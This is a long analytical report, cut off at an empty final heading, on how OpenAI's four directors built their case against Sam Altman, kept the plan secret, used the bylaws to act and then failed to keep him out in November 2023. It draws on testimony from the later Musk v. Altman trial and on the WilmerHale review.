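# How OpenAI's board prepared and carried out the 2023 firing of Sam Altman

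## The board, its powers and the five days in outline

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Over the next three days, executives, investors and almost the entire staff turned against the directors. Late on Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four people who had voted him out gave up their seats.

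The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors who did not work at the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Formally, they needed nobody's permission. Microsoft and the staff had no say in the vote, though the directors turned out to need their cooperation. That mismatch came from how the founders set up OpenAI.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

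The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an essay the journalist Casey Newton wrote during the crisis, they had also considered a government project, which looked unattainable, and a venture-backed startup. They rejected the startup because they did not want a single for-profit company to control a superintelligence. They set out to raise $1 billion. Training large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, costs more than that, so in 2019 Altman created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Microsoft put in $1 billion at the start and had committed $13 billion by late 2023.

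OpenAI's nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, and through it governed the for-profit business, in which Microsoft held a minority interest (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). A majority of the nonprofit's board could therefore hire and fire the head of the whole enterprise. The directors had to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' profits. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

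OpenAI's investors agreed to a cap on their returns, in some cases as high as 100 times their investment, and OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, contrasts this with an ordinary company, whose shareholders elect the directors and can sue them if they neglect their duties. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and typically only its directors and the state attorney general can bring such a suit. Fan and Nguyen point out that venture capital firms also tend to take seats on the boards of startups they back. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, and gained a non-voting observer only after the crisis.

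The founding papers attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed in California, bar the corporation from issuing stock and make its directors its only members. Only members may elect or remove a director, so outsiders have no vote. The board may remove any officer "with or without cause", subject to any rights under the officer's employment contract. These bylaws date from January 2016 and must have changed since, because they allow at most seven directors and the board had nine at the start of 2023, but nothing suggests that a later version let outsiders vote. In the week of the firing, the law and business specialist Karen Brenner told Fortune (2023) that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally".

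Employees had no vote either, but they had a lot of money at stake. Many held equity in OpenAI's for-profit arm, and a tender offer was pending that November in which investors would buy shares from staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such groups "superstakeholders": people and firms that a company cannot do without and that also share in its future profits. It argues that OpenAI's founders protected the mission from shareholders but left it exposed to Microsoft and their own engineers.

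### Six directors and three empty seats

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the vote of 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Not told |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | Not told |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted to dismiss |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Voted to dismiss |
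| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation | Voted to dismiss |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Voted to dismiss |

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever helped found OpenAI. D'Angelo and McCauley joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021. In its announcement of the firing, OpenAI (2023) stressed that the independent directors held no equity in the company. Fan and Nguyen doubt that holding no equity made the directors disinterested. They count Poe, a chatbot platform that D'Angelo's company was developing, as a competitor to OpenAI, although D'Angelo has described it as closer to a collaborator. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and effort available. Many of its members worry about catastrophe from AI.

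Three other directors had left earlier in the year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) listed them when the last one went:

- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, announced his departure in March and cited conflicts with his investments. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) later reported that Altman had insisted on it.
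- Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, also left in March. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, gives the date as 23 March and found no stated reason.
- Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left in July to run for president.

The remaining directors could not agree with Altman on who should fill the empty seats, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a New York Times reconstruction that drew on interviews with more than 25 people. With those seats empty, the board had six members instead of nine, and a majority took four votes instead of five. The three independent directors therefore needed only one insider, and Sutskever joined them in the autumn of 2023.

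### From the vote to the agreement

Times are Pacific, and most come from the account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

- **Thursday 16 November.** In the afternoon the four directors hold a 15-minute video call and vote one by one to dismiss Altman.
- **Friday 17 November, about noon.** They tell Altman, who is in Las Vegas, by video call. OpenAI announces the dismissal, names its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, and takes Brockman off the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learns of it only minutes before the public does.
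- **Friday 17 November, later.** About 15 executives question the directors and demand that they resign. Brockman quits the company.
- **Saturday 18 November.** Shortly before 8 a.m. D'Angelo and McCauley phone Altman and ask him to help steady the company. Murati tells the board that she can no longer serve as interim chief executive. Talks begin on Altman's return.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman's side gives the directors until 10 a.m. to resign. A day of talks ends without a deal, and in the evening the board names Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the second interim chief executive.
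- **Sunday 19 November, just before midnight.** Nadella announces that Microsoft is hiring Altman and Brockman.
- **Monday 20 November.** More than 700 of about 770 employees sign the staff letter, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns and Altman returns. Sutskever signs it too.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** D'Angelo and Altman negotiate directly. Shortly after 10 p.m., by then 22 November on the East Coast, OpenAI announces an agreement in principle: Altman returns as chief executive without a board seat, and D'Angelo stays on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

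### What it would have meant for the removal to hold

The removal failed within five days, if success meant that Altman stayed out and a successor chosen by the board ran a working company.

The second half of the test seems fair because it holds the four directors to their own aim. Directors who owe their duty to humanity might accept the ruin of a company if the mission required it, but these four did not set out to ruin OpenAI. In their announcement they said that they expected "a seamless transition" while they searched for a permanent chief executive. A former director quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* said the purpose of the firing was to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

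After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and OpenAI summarised the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion". By then Altman had been back in charge for more than three months, so the authority to fire him had not been enough to keep him out. WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which bears on whether the directors were right to want him gone. That question is separate from whether the firing was lawful and whether it lasted.

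The result is also a poor measure of the plan, because luck affects whether a plan succeeds. By Monday 20 November, Newton could report that more than 95 percent of the staff had signed the letter, and it was easy to write, as he did in Platformer, that the board "was never going to win a fight" with Altman. That was much less obvious at noon on Friday. Altman first responded to the news by asking "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive, though he changed his mind within hours.

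It is fairer to judge the four directors by what they knew on 16 November and what they could have found out by then without revealing the plan. By that standard, they could have foreseen some of what went wrong. They knew, or could have learned by asking, how much equity the staff held and that a share sale was coming. They also feared that Altman would rally his network against them, which is why they kept the plan secret. Nadella's public offer to Altman and his colleagues, two and a half days after the announcement, was harder to foresee in that form, and the directors deserve some leeway on such points.

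### The witnesses and their interests

Much of the best evidence about the firing comes from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit purpose and sought Altman's removal. A jury in Oakland heard the case in the spring of 2026. Its verdict concerned Musk's claims and does not settle how well the four directors handled the firing, but lawyers on both sides questioned witnesses under oath about the firing. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, while OpenAI's lawyers pressed witnesses on the board's haste and its reliance on hearsay.

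Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025, and only part of the transcript is public. He is the closest witness to the planning, but his role and interests make his testimony hard to weigh. He wrote the 52-page memo of complaints about Altman for the independent directors, voted for the dismissal and, within three days, signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He owned OpenAI equity at the time. He testified that he had not worried about losing it, and his lawyer stopped him from saying how much it was worth. He also assumed, but did not know, that OpenAI was paying his legal fees. He called the process "rushed" and attributed that to the board's inexperience, but he was speaking two years later and after changing sides.

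Toner and McCauley lost their seats over the vote and have a strong motive to defend it. The jury heard testimony from both. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report Toner's explanation that there was "no one single cause" for the firing but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman, whose job was at risk, rejected such descriptions of himself when he testified.

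Murati's position is the most complicated. She supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, agreed to become interim chief executive, and by Monday was the first name on the staff letter. Each role gives her a reason to play down the others. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded her own AI company. Nadella testified as the head of Microsoft, which was a defendant in the suit. Microsoft also held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit arm after a reorganisation in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

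D'Angelo is the only one of the four directors who kept his seat on OpenAI's board, and he still holds it. He took part in nearly every important conversation, from collecting complaints to negotiating the final deal with Altman. He appears never to have published a full account.

Two 2025 books by journalists, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, add detail to many scenes. Both rely heavily on interviews, often with unnamed people, so readers cannot always tell whose interests shaped a story.

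Other records are still not public. WilmerHale's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, as Fan and Nguyen note, but OpenAI has released only its short summary of their findings. Sutskever also wrote a second memo, which criticized Brockman, and sent it to the board. His lawyers have a copy, but the public has not seen it.

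## Building the case and choosing the moment

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. In his deposition he would not call this planning, because for most of that time removal "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd made removal possible, although by 2025 he could no longer say who had left. At the trial in May 2026 he again said he had weighed his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

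Sutskever hardly knew Toner and McCauley, two of the directors whose votes he needed. In 2023 he had spoken with them "not too frequently", and he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which summarises part of Hagey's book, describes him taking his concerns to Toner and then talking in secret with the other independent directors. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a summary of Hao's reporting, says he told the three directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". By then they had found that Altman "had not been forthcoming with them" on a range of issues.

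Sutskever also had a recent grievance. In October Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Some directors thought he was asking them to choose between him and Altman, though his lawyer has called it "categorically false" that he threatened to quit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that he appealed to the board after losing some of his responsibilities that month, although directors had begun discussing Altman's removal earlier in the autumn. Sutskever had formed his opinion of Altman long before the promotion, but his recent loss of standing in the company gave the independent directors a reason to check what he told them.

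### A memo built on one person's screenshots

After some of these talks, one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with his 52-page memo, which accused Altman on the first page of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". It then went through individual episodes, with screenshots, and named people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever thought the appropriate action was "Termination". He sent the memo to the three independent directors in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak.

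The format suited its readers, the independent directors, who had jobs elsewhere and saw little of how Altman treated his executives from day to day. Each episode on its own could pass for a misunderstanding, and Sutskever wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence".

Most of the pieces, perhaps all, came from Murati. She supplied the text messages between Altman and Brockman and a copy of her own written review of Altman. She was also the source for several stories that no screenshot could prove. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever went through what he had done to check them:

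- **Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer.** Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against each other. Murati had told him so, citing a conversation with Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap. Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him.
- **Greg Brockman, president.** Sutskever wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. This also came from Murati, and he did not check it with Brockman.
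- **Diane Yoon.** Sutskever described her as present at meetings between Murati and Altman, in a part of the memo about alleged retaliation. He did not speak to her.
- **Jason Kwon, a senior executive with responsibility for legal matters.** Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting Kwon's opinion to Murati, and did not speak to Kwon either.

When asked why he had not approached these four people, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed Murati. Approaching them was also risky, because any of them might have told Altman, and Brockman almost certainly would have. But Sutskever did not claim to have weighed that risk for each of them.

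The evidence about Kwon was better than hearsay because the directors had his own words, but it also shows where the memo fell short. The episode concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review releases. Altman had apparently told Murati that, according to Kwon, it did not. Murati asked Kwon in a workplace chat, and he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Yet in 2025 Sutskever could not say whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had been for or against that. "Back then, I thought I knew it," he said. He now calls second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

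In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors investigate further by talking to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he listed Peter Welinder as a witness. He testified that he did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to speak to any of the three, and that as far as he knew nobody spoke to Welinder. But the independent directors could have made calls without telling him. Bloomberg reported that some senior executives had brought the directors complaints despite fearing what Altman might do if he found out. The directors also talked with Murati. According to Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

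However, these people all had complaints. There is no sign that the directors sought out anyone who might have given Altman's side of an episode. They would have learned from such interviews which parts of the memo were safe to use.

### What the independent directors had seen themselves

The directors based their decision to fire Altman on more than the memo. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, by the journalist Heath, includes extracts from the depositions of Toner and McCauley. In one extract, a lawyer asked McCauley about six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision.

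| Incident | How the independent directors knew |
|---|---|
| Altman told the board that the joint safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had approved only one |
| Altman did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's review | An employee told McCauley as she left a board meeting |
| Altman did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | They learned about it on Twitter |
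| The search for a new director with expertise in AI safety stalled | They took part in the search |
| Altman told directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | McCauley told them she had said no such thing |
| Altman told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the panel's review | They saw screenshots |

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of Hagey's account, gives the number of approvals. The detail about Twitter comes from Toner's 2024 podcast interview, as reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). The lawyer chose the six incidents, so the list may not match the directors' own ranking. Even so, only the last rests on screenshots, and the directors could have recounted the other five from their own emails, meetings and conversations.

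Toner described further incidents in her deposition. At a dinner, other guests asked D'Angelo about the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund. He emailed the board to ask how it worked, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned it. Altman has said that he did not profit from the fund. Toner objected that he had not disclosed his stake while serving as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

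After Hurd left the board to run for president, Altman, who expected him to return after the campaign, proposed giving it several hundred thousand dollars. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner told Altman this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner took the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence".

The search for new directors stalled. The candidates included the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups, and Toner said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. A chief executive would normally want commercial experience on a board, so this part of the case would have persuaded few outsiders. It mattered to the directors because they could not strengthen their oversight of Altman without new members, and he had a say in who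 they would be.

In April 2023 Altman tried to move D'Angelo off the board. He wrote to the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora's product Poe used language models from several companies. This surprised Toner, because the board had recently agreed that a conflict became unacceptable when a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, and Quora did not train any. When she pointed this out, Brockman argued instead that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director caused confusion inside OpenAI. Toner phoned Altman and got him to agree to raise the problem with D'Angelo before going further. She later found out that Altman had never tried to resolve it and had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. She concluded that Altman and Brockman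 were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

This was the stronger half of the case because the directors had witnessed these incidents themselves. They could describe them without exposing an employee, and they had some of the exchanges in writing. The memo added complaints of similar behaviour from executives close to Altman.

### The advice they took

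The four directors had a legal team and, according to Toner, could tell almost nobody else about the plan. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review also lists "advisors to the prior Board" among the people the firm interviewed. The only advice that has become public came from OpenAI's outside lawyer, who, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, told the directors to limit what they said publicly about the removal.

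A lawyer has good reasons to advise saying little, since a short statement gives a dismissed executive less to sue over and reveals less about the employees who complained. WilmerHale later found that the statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". But besides limiting legal risk, the directors had to persuade the staff to accept a new chief executive, and saying little did not help with that.

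There is little evidence of communications work. *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI* reports that after the announcement, OpenAI's executives received a packet of crisis talking points, which contained no more about the reasons for the firing than the public statement did. Somebody had therefore thought about what executives would need to say on Friday afternoon, but either did not know the reasons or could not include them.

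In *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the directors, who had been talking for weeks without a leak, had time to prepare clear statements and ask the executives who had complained to go on the record. He is right about the statements, which the directors could have drafted with only their lawyers' help. Getting executives on the record was harder, because anyone asked would have guessed the purpose, and these executives were already afraid of Altman. The directors might reasonably have asked one or two of them at most, and Murati was the obvious first choice.

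### Why they acted in mid-November

Toner said in an interview transcribed as *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* that by late October the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman. A dispute over her board seat then made the question more urgent.

That month Helen Toner's centre at Georgetown published a paper in which she and her co-authors praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off elsewhere. Altman told her that the paper could cause problems because the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. She offered to write the board an apology, and he accepted. He then spoke to other directors one at a time. According to people who described the calls to Bloomberg, he told some of them that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to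 go." The directors compared their accounts and asked McCauley, who denied saying it. OpenAI has said that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". The independent directors saw this as the second attempt in about six months to remove one of them.

Claiming McCauley's support was useful because Altman and Brockman needed two more votes to remove Toner, if the ordinary majority of four applied. They could plausibly get one from Sutskever, who testified that he had found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate", had discussed her departure with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point". Within weeks, he voted with Toner to dismiss Altman.

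As long as the three independent directors voted together, they could stop Altman from removing Toner or filling the empty seats with allies, but they needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss him. If Sutskever had resigned from the board, they would have had three of the five remaining votes, enough to dismiss Altman themselves. The risk was that he would stay and change his mind. He also had a lot to lose. A text message from Lightcap during the crisis suggests that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion, according to Heath.

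The directors also feared that Altman would learn of the plan and stop it, and that risk grew with each person they consulted. Together, these were good reasons not to wait until the new year, but weaker reasons to treat the vote as the end of the problem. Sutskever could change his mind after the vote as well as before it, and the pressure on him would be far greater by then. The independent directors knew that he had been on the other side of the Toner dispute only weeks earlier. They needed a case that would still convince people if he withdrew his support.

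On 16 November all four signed the document that dismissed Altman.

### Haste and the missing inquiry

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for a year, but he spent that year waiting for the votes. Board members collected the evidence and decided what to tell people within a few weeks in the autumn of 2023. Sutskever later said that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced.

WilmerHale reached a similar view. According to OpenAI's summary, reported in Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the firm found that the directors acted on "an abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no advance notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no opportunity to address their concerns. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. But Taylor, by then the chairman,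 told reporters on a call that the review had concluded that the directors "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

There are reasons to be careful with the review. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board under a deal that needed Altman's agreement, and OpenAI wrote the summary while Altman was running the company. Taylor has since said there was "no need for a formal written report" because the lawyers briefed the two of them orally. Some people close to the inquiry complained that it was too narrow, while lawyers who worked on it called it independent and comprehensive. These doubts matter most for the review's judgement of Altman's conduct. Its findings about the board's process are more reliable, because the former directors do not deny that they moved fast, in secret and without a hearing, though they say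 they had to.

Three of the six incidents McCauley described involved safety reviews, yet WilmerHale concluded that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The two accounts are consistent if the directors objected less to a particular product being dangerous than to Altman misinforming them about whether anyone had checked it. They believed they could not supervise a chief executive who did not give them clear information.

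Toner has given the fullest reply to the charge of haste. She said in her podcast interview that Altman could come up with "some innocuous sounding explanation" for any single incident, but that the damage to the directors' trust built up over years. On that view, a hearing would have produced more explanations and warned Altman. She could also point to the April episode with D'Angelo, when she had taken the ordinary route of raising a problem with Altman and agreeing on a next step, and he had not followed through. Lawler reported in The Verge that Toner believed Altman would have worked against the directors as soon as he had "any inkling" of what they intended.

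That is a fair answer about the hearing, but a weaker excuse for the lack of an inquiry, because directors who no longer trusted Altman's explanations had a greater need for evidence that did not depend on him.

An outside law firm could have supplied such evidence. Staff who feared Altman might have spoken more freely to lawyers than to a director, and a finding from a respected firm would have carried weight with Microsoft and with employees who had never met Toner or McCauley. Altman would also have had a chance to respond. But WilmerHale's later review took three months, from 8 December 2023 to 8 March 2024. Interviews across the company could not have stayed secret for that long, and Altman would have remained in office throughout, free to win back Sutskever. If the directors' fears about him were correct, a full inquiry might well have ended with Toner off the board and Altman secure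 in his job.

The decision not to commission a full inquiry while Altman remained in charge is defensible, but the lack of smaller checks is harder to defend. A director may ask for company records without giving a reason, as Toner did when she asked for the GPT-4 approvals. She or D'Angelo could have asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel. A lawyer could have interviewed Murati, who already knew about the complaints because most of them were hers, and separated what she had witnessed from what others had told her. The directors could also have cut the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe, which concerned other companies and were hard to prove. These steps would have taken a few days and required the directors to tell almost nobody new.

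### When people asked for reasons

Within hours of the firing, Nadella phoned D'Angelo and asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said "No" and spoke in generalities. That afternoon the directors told executives that Altman had lied to the board, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

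The memo was of little use to the directors in those conversations. Kwon, one of the executives they spoke to that afternoon, accused the directors of breaching their duties. If a director had described the GPT-4 Turbo episode, Kwon could have disputed it on the spot, and nobody had asked him beforehand what he would say. Lightcap, the supposed source of the Y Combinator story, told staff in a memo the next day that the firing was due to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Murati could have vouched for most of the material, but she evidently hadn't agreed to. Toner later complained that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them.

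Much of what Murati supplied may have been sound. In testimony played at the 2026 trial, she stood by her criticisms of Altman, and she has said elsewhere that everything she shared was accurate. But in November 2023 the directors had not tested the material and did not know which parts would survive a challenge, so it was prudent to keep the memo out of the argument.

The directors were also wary of citing their own experiences with Altman. During the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views when he was trying to get one of them removed. Bloomberg reported that the directors worried an apology for one incident would make it look like the only reason for the firing. A written account of several incidents, agreed before the vote, would have addressed that concern. It could have covered the GPT-4 approvals, the startup fund and the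 calls about Toner without using any screenshots from Murati.

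## Keeping the plan among four directors

The directors could have written such an account without telling anyone else about the plan. Most other preparations would have required involving more people, and the directors chose to skip those preparations. In her 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, Toner said they had been "very careful, very deliberate" about whom they told.

### Who knew, and when

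| When | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| October to mid-November 2023 | The four directors | The whole plan |
| Some time before the vote | The directors' lawyers | That the directors meant to dismiss Altman |
| October to mid-November 2023 | Murati and other executives with complaints | That directors were listening to complaints about Altman |
| Thursday 16 November, evening | Murati | That Altman was out and the directors wanted her as interim chief executive |
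| Friday 17 November, about noon | Altman | That he had lost his job |
| A few minutes later | Brockman | That he had lost his board seat but could keep his job |

More people could have guessed the plan than knew it. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and he testified that he probably showed her the finished memo and showed it to nobody else at OpenAI. The other executives who had complained could have guessed too. None of them seems to have warned Altman. He joined the Friday call expecting to talk to Sutskever and realised something was wrong when he saw the three independent directors, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

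### How four directors could act without the other two

Brockman chaired the board, and a chairman normally decides when it meets. Evan Epstein, who teaches law in San Francisco, was astonished that Brockman had not known about the plan. "So how are these meetings taking place?" he asked in an interview for *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023).

The likely answer is that the directors did not need a formal meeting. Under the 2016 bylaws that OpenAI filed in California, they could have acted in writing, in two steps:

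1. **Remove Altman and Brockman from the board.** Directors are also the corporation's members, and only members can remove a director. Members may act in writing, without notice, if enough of them sign to have won a vote with everyone present. With six members, that took four signatures.
2. **Dismiss Altman as chief executive.** This is a decision for the board, which may also act in writing, but only if every director signs. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, the remaining four could do so.

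This reconstruction fits the trial evidence. Field reports that all four directors signed a document on 16 November that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. The 15-minute video call that afternoon was probably not a valid board meeting, because the bylaws require 48 hours' notice to every director and nobody had notified Altman or Brockman.

The public record does not show whether the directors took this route, because the version of the bylaws in force that November does not seem to be public. The older papers also contradict each other. Under the certificate of incorporation, filed in December 2015, the corporation has no members. Read literally, that would leave nobody able to remove a director, which can hardly have been the intention. The document dismissing Altman would also have lacked a signature it needed under the 2016 rules if Brockman was still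 a director when the four directors signed it. Fortune reported that they removed Brockman shortly after firing Altman, but that may simply be the order in which the two men heard the news.

These doubts had little effect in practice. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* also interprets the 2016 bylaws as allowing a majority to add or remove directors. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, concluded that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board had been enough to fire the chief executive. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion. Altman and Brockman fought the decision through staff and investors, but apparently never in court.

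Since October 2025, firing the chief executive has required two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors. Under such a rule, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could have fired Altman in November 2023 without Sutskever, though OpenAI's critics see the rule as protection for Altman.

The four could also have called a proper meeting. Under the 2016 bylaws any two directors could do so, and the notice had to give the date, place and time but not the purpose. Altman would have heard the complaints and had a chance to answer them, Brockman could not have said he was left out, and four votes would still have won. But Sutskever would have had to vote in front of Altman and Brockman after hearing both men's arguments. He had so recently sided with Altman over Toner's seat that the other three had good reason to avoid that.

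### The argument for secrecy

Sutskever said he had not sent his memo to Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". When a lawyer asked what harm he had hoped to prevent with the self-deleting email, Sutskever could cite only "a generalized concern". Toner said that at the first hint of a move against him, Altman would "pull out all the stops" to keep the directors from reaching a vote.

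Altman's record gave the four directors reason to keep the plan to themselves. Between March and October 2023, he had insisted on Hoffman's departure and tried to remove first D'Angelo and then Toner from the board. During the dispute over Toner's paper, he emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her, which suggests that he was willing to bring staff into a quarrel with a director. According to *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman responded to criticism from Murati by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she told him that she would not share her feedback with the board.

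Some of this evidence is disputed. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical blog post from 2024, points out that the press accounts of Altman's calls about Toner relied on anonymous sources, who may have been only Toner and McCauley. The accounts also differed, and the Wall Street Journal wrote only that Altman had "left a misleading perception". Altman said that he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection. The case is stronger now than in 2024, because McCauley has since testified that Altman misrepresented her. According to Mowshowitz, Sutskever was the director Altman told that McCauley held that opinion. If so, Sutskever, whose vote the other directors most needed, had experienced Altman's methods himself.

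However, D'Angelo and Toner both kept their seats. The record suggests that Altman would have tried to stop the vote, but not that he could have split the three independent directors. He had a much better chance of winning back Sutskever, so secrecy was mainly a way to keep him from doing that before Sutskever signed.

Secrecy was much less useful against the directors' other fear, that Altman would rally his network. As soon as the news broke, a message saying "Sam is out" reached a WhatsApp group of more than 100 Silicon Valley chief executives, and by Saturday more than two dozen supporters were working from Altman's house. They needed no advance warning to do this, so surprise delayed them by perhaps a day.

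### What each extra person would have cost

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If n people know the secret and each leaks it independently with the same probability p, it stays secret with probability (1 − p)^n. The values of p below are only illustrations.

| People who know | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 81% | 66% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 12% |

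If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking, four people keep the secret about four times in five, and twenty people about one time in three. This supports the directors' instinct to keep the group small, but the calculation leaves out most of what they had to decide.

Some people were more likely to leak the plan than others, so the directors could protect it by choosing whom to tell rather than just limiting how many people knew. Brockman would almost certainly have told Altman, while a lawyer has a professional duty to stay silent and no reason to break it.

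The risk of a leak also depends on how long people know. If each person has a 5 percent chance of talking over four weeks, spread evenly, the chance on a single day is about 0.2 percent. Telling ten people a day ahead would then add a risk of about 2 percent, compared with 40 percent for telling them four weeks ahead. People are most likely to talk just after they hear startling news, so 2 percent is too low, but the risk would probably still be far smaller than over four weeks.

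Most importantly, the formula leaves out what a person could contribute. Suppose the removal had a 50 percent chance of holding if the plan stayed secret until the vote, and no chance if it leaked before then. Telling someone with a 5 percent risk of leaking would be worthwhile if their help raised that 50 percent to more than about 53 percent, because 0.95 × 53 is slightly more than 50. A useful adviser or a committed interim chief executive could easily have made that much difference, but a tenth person with nothing particular to do would not have.

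### What the directors went without

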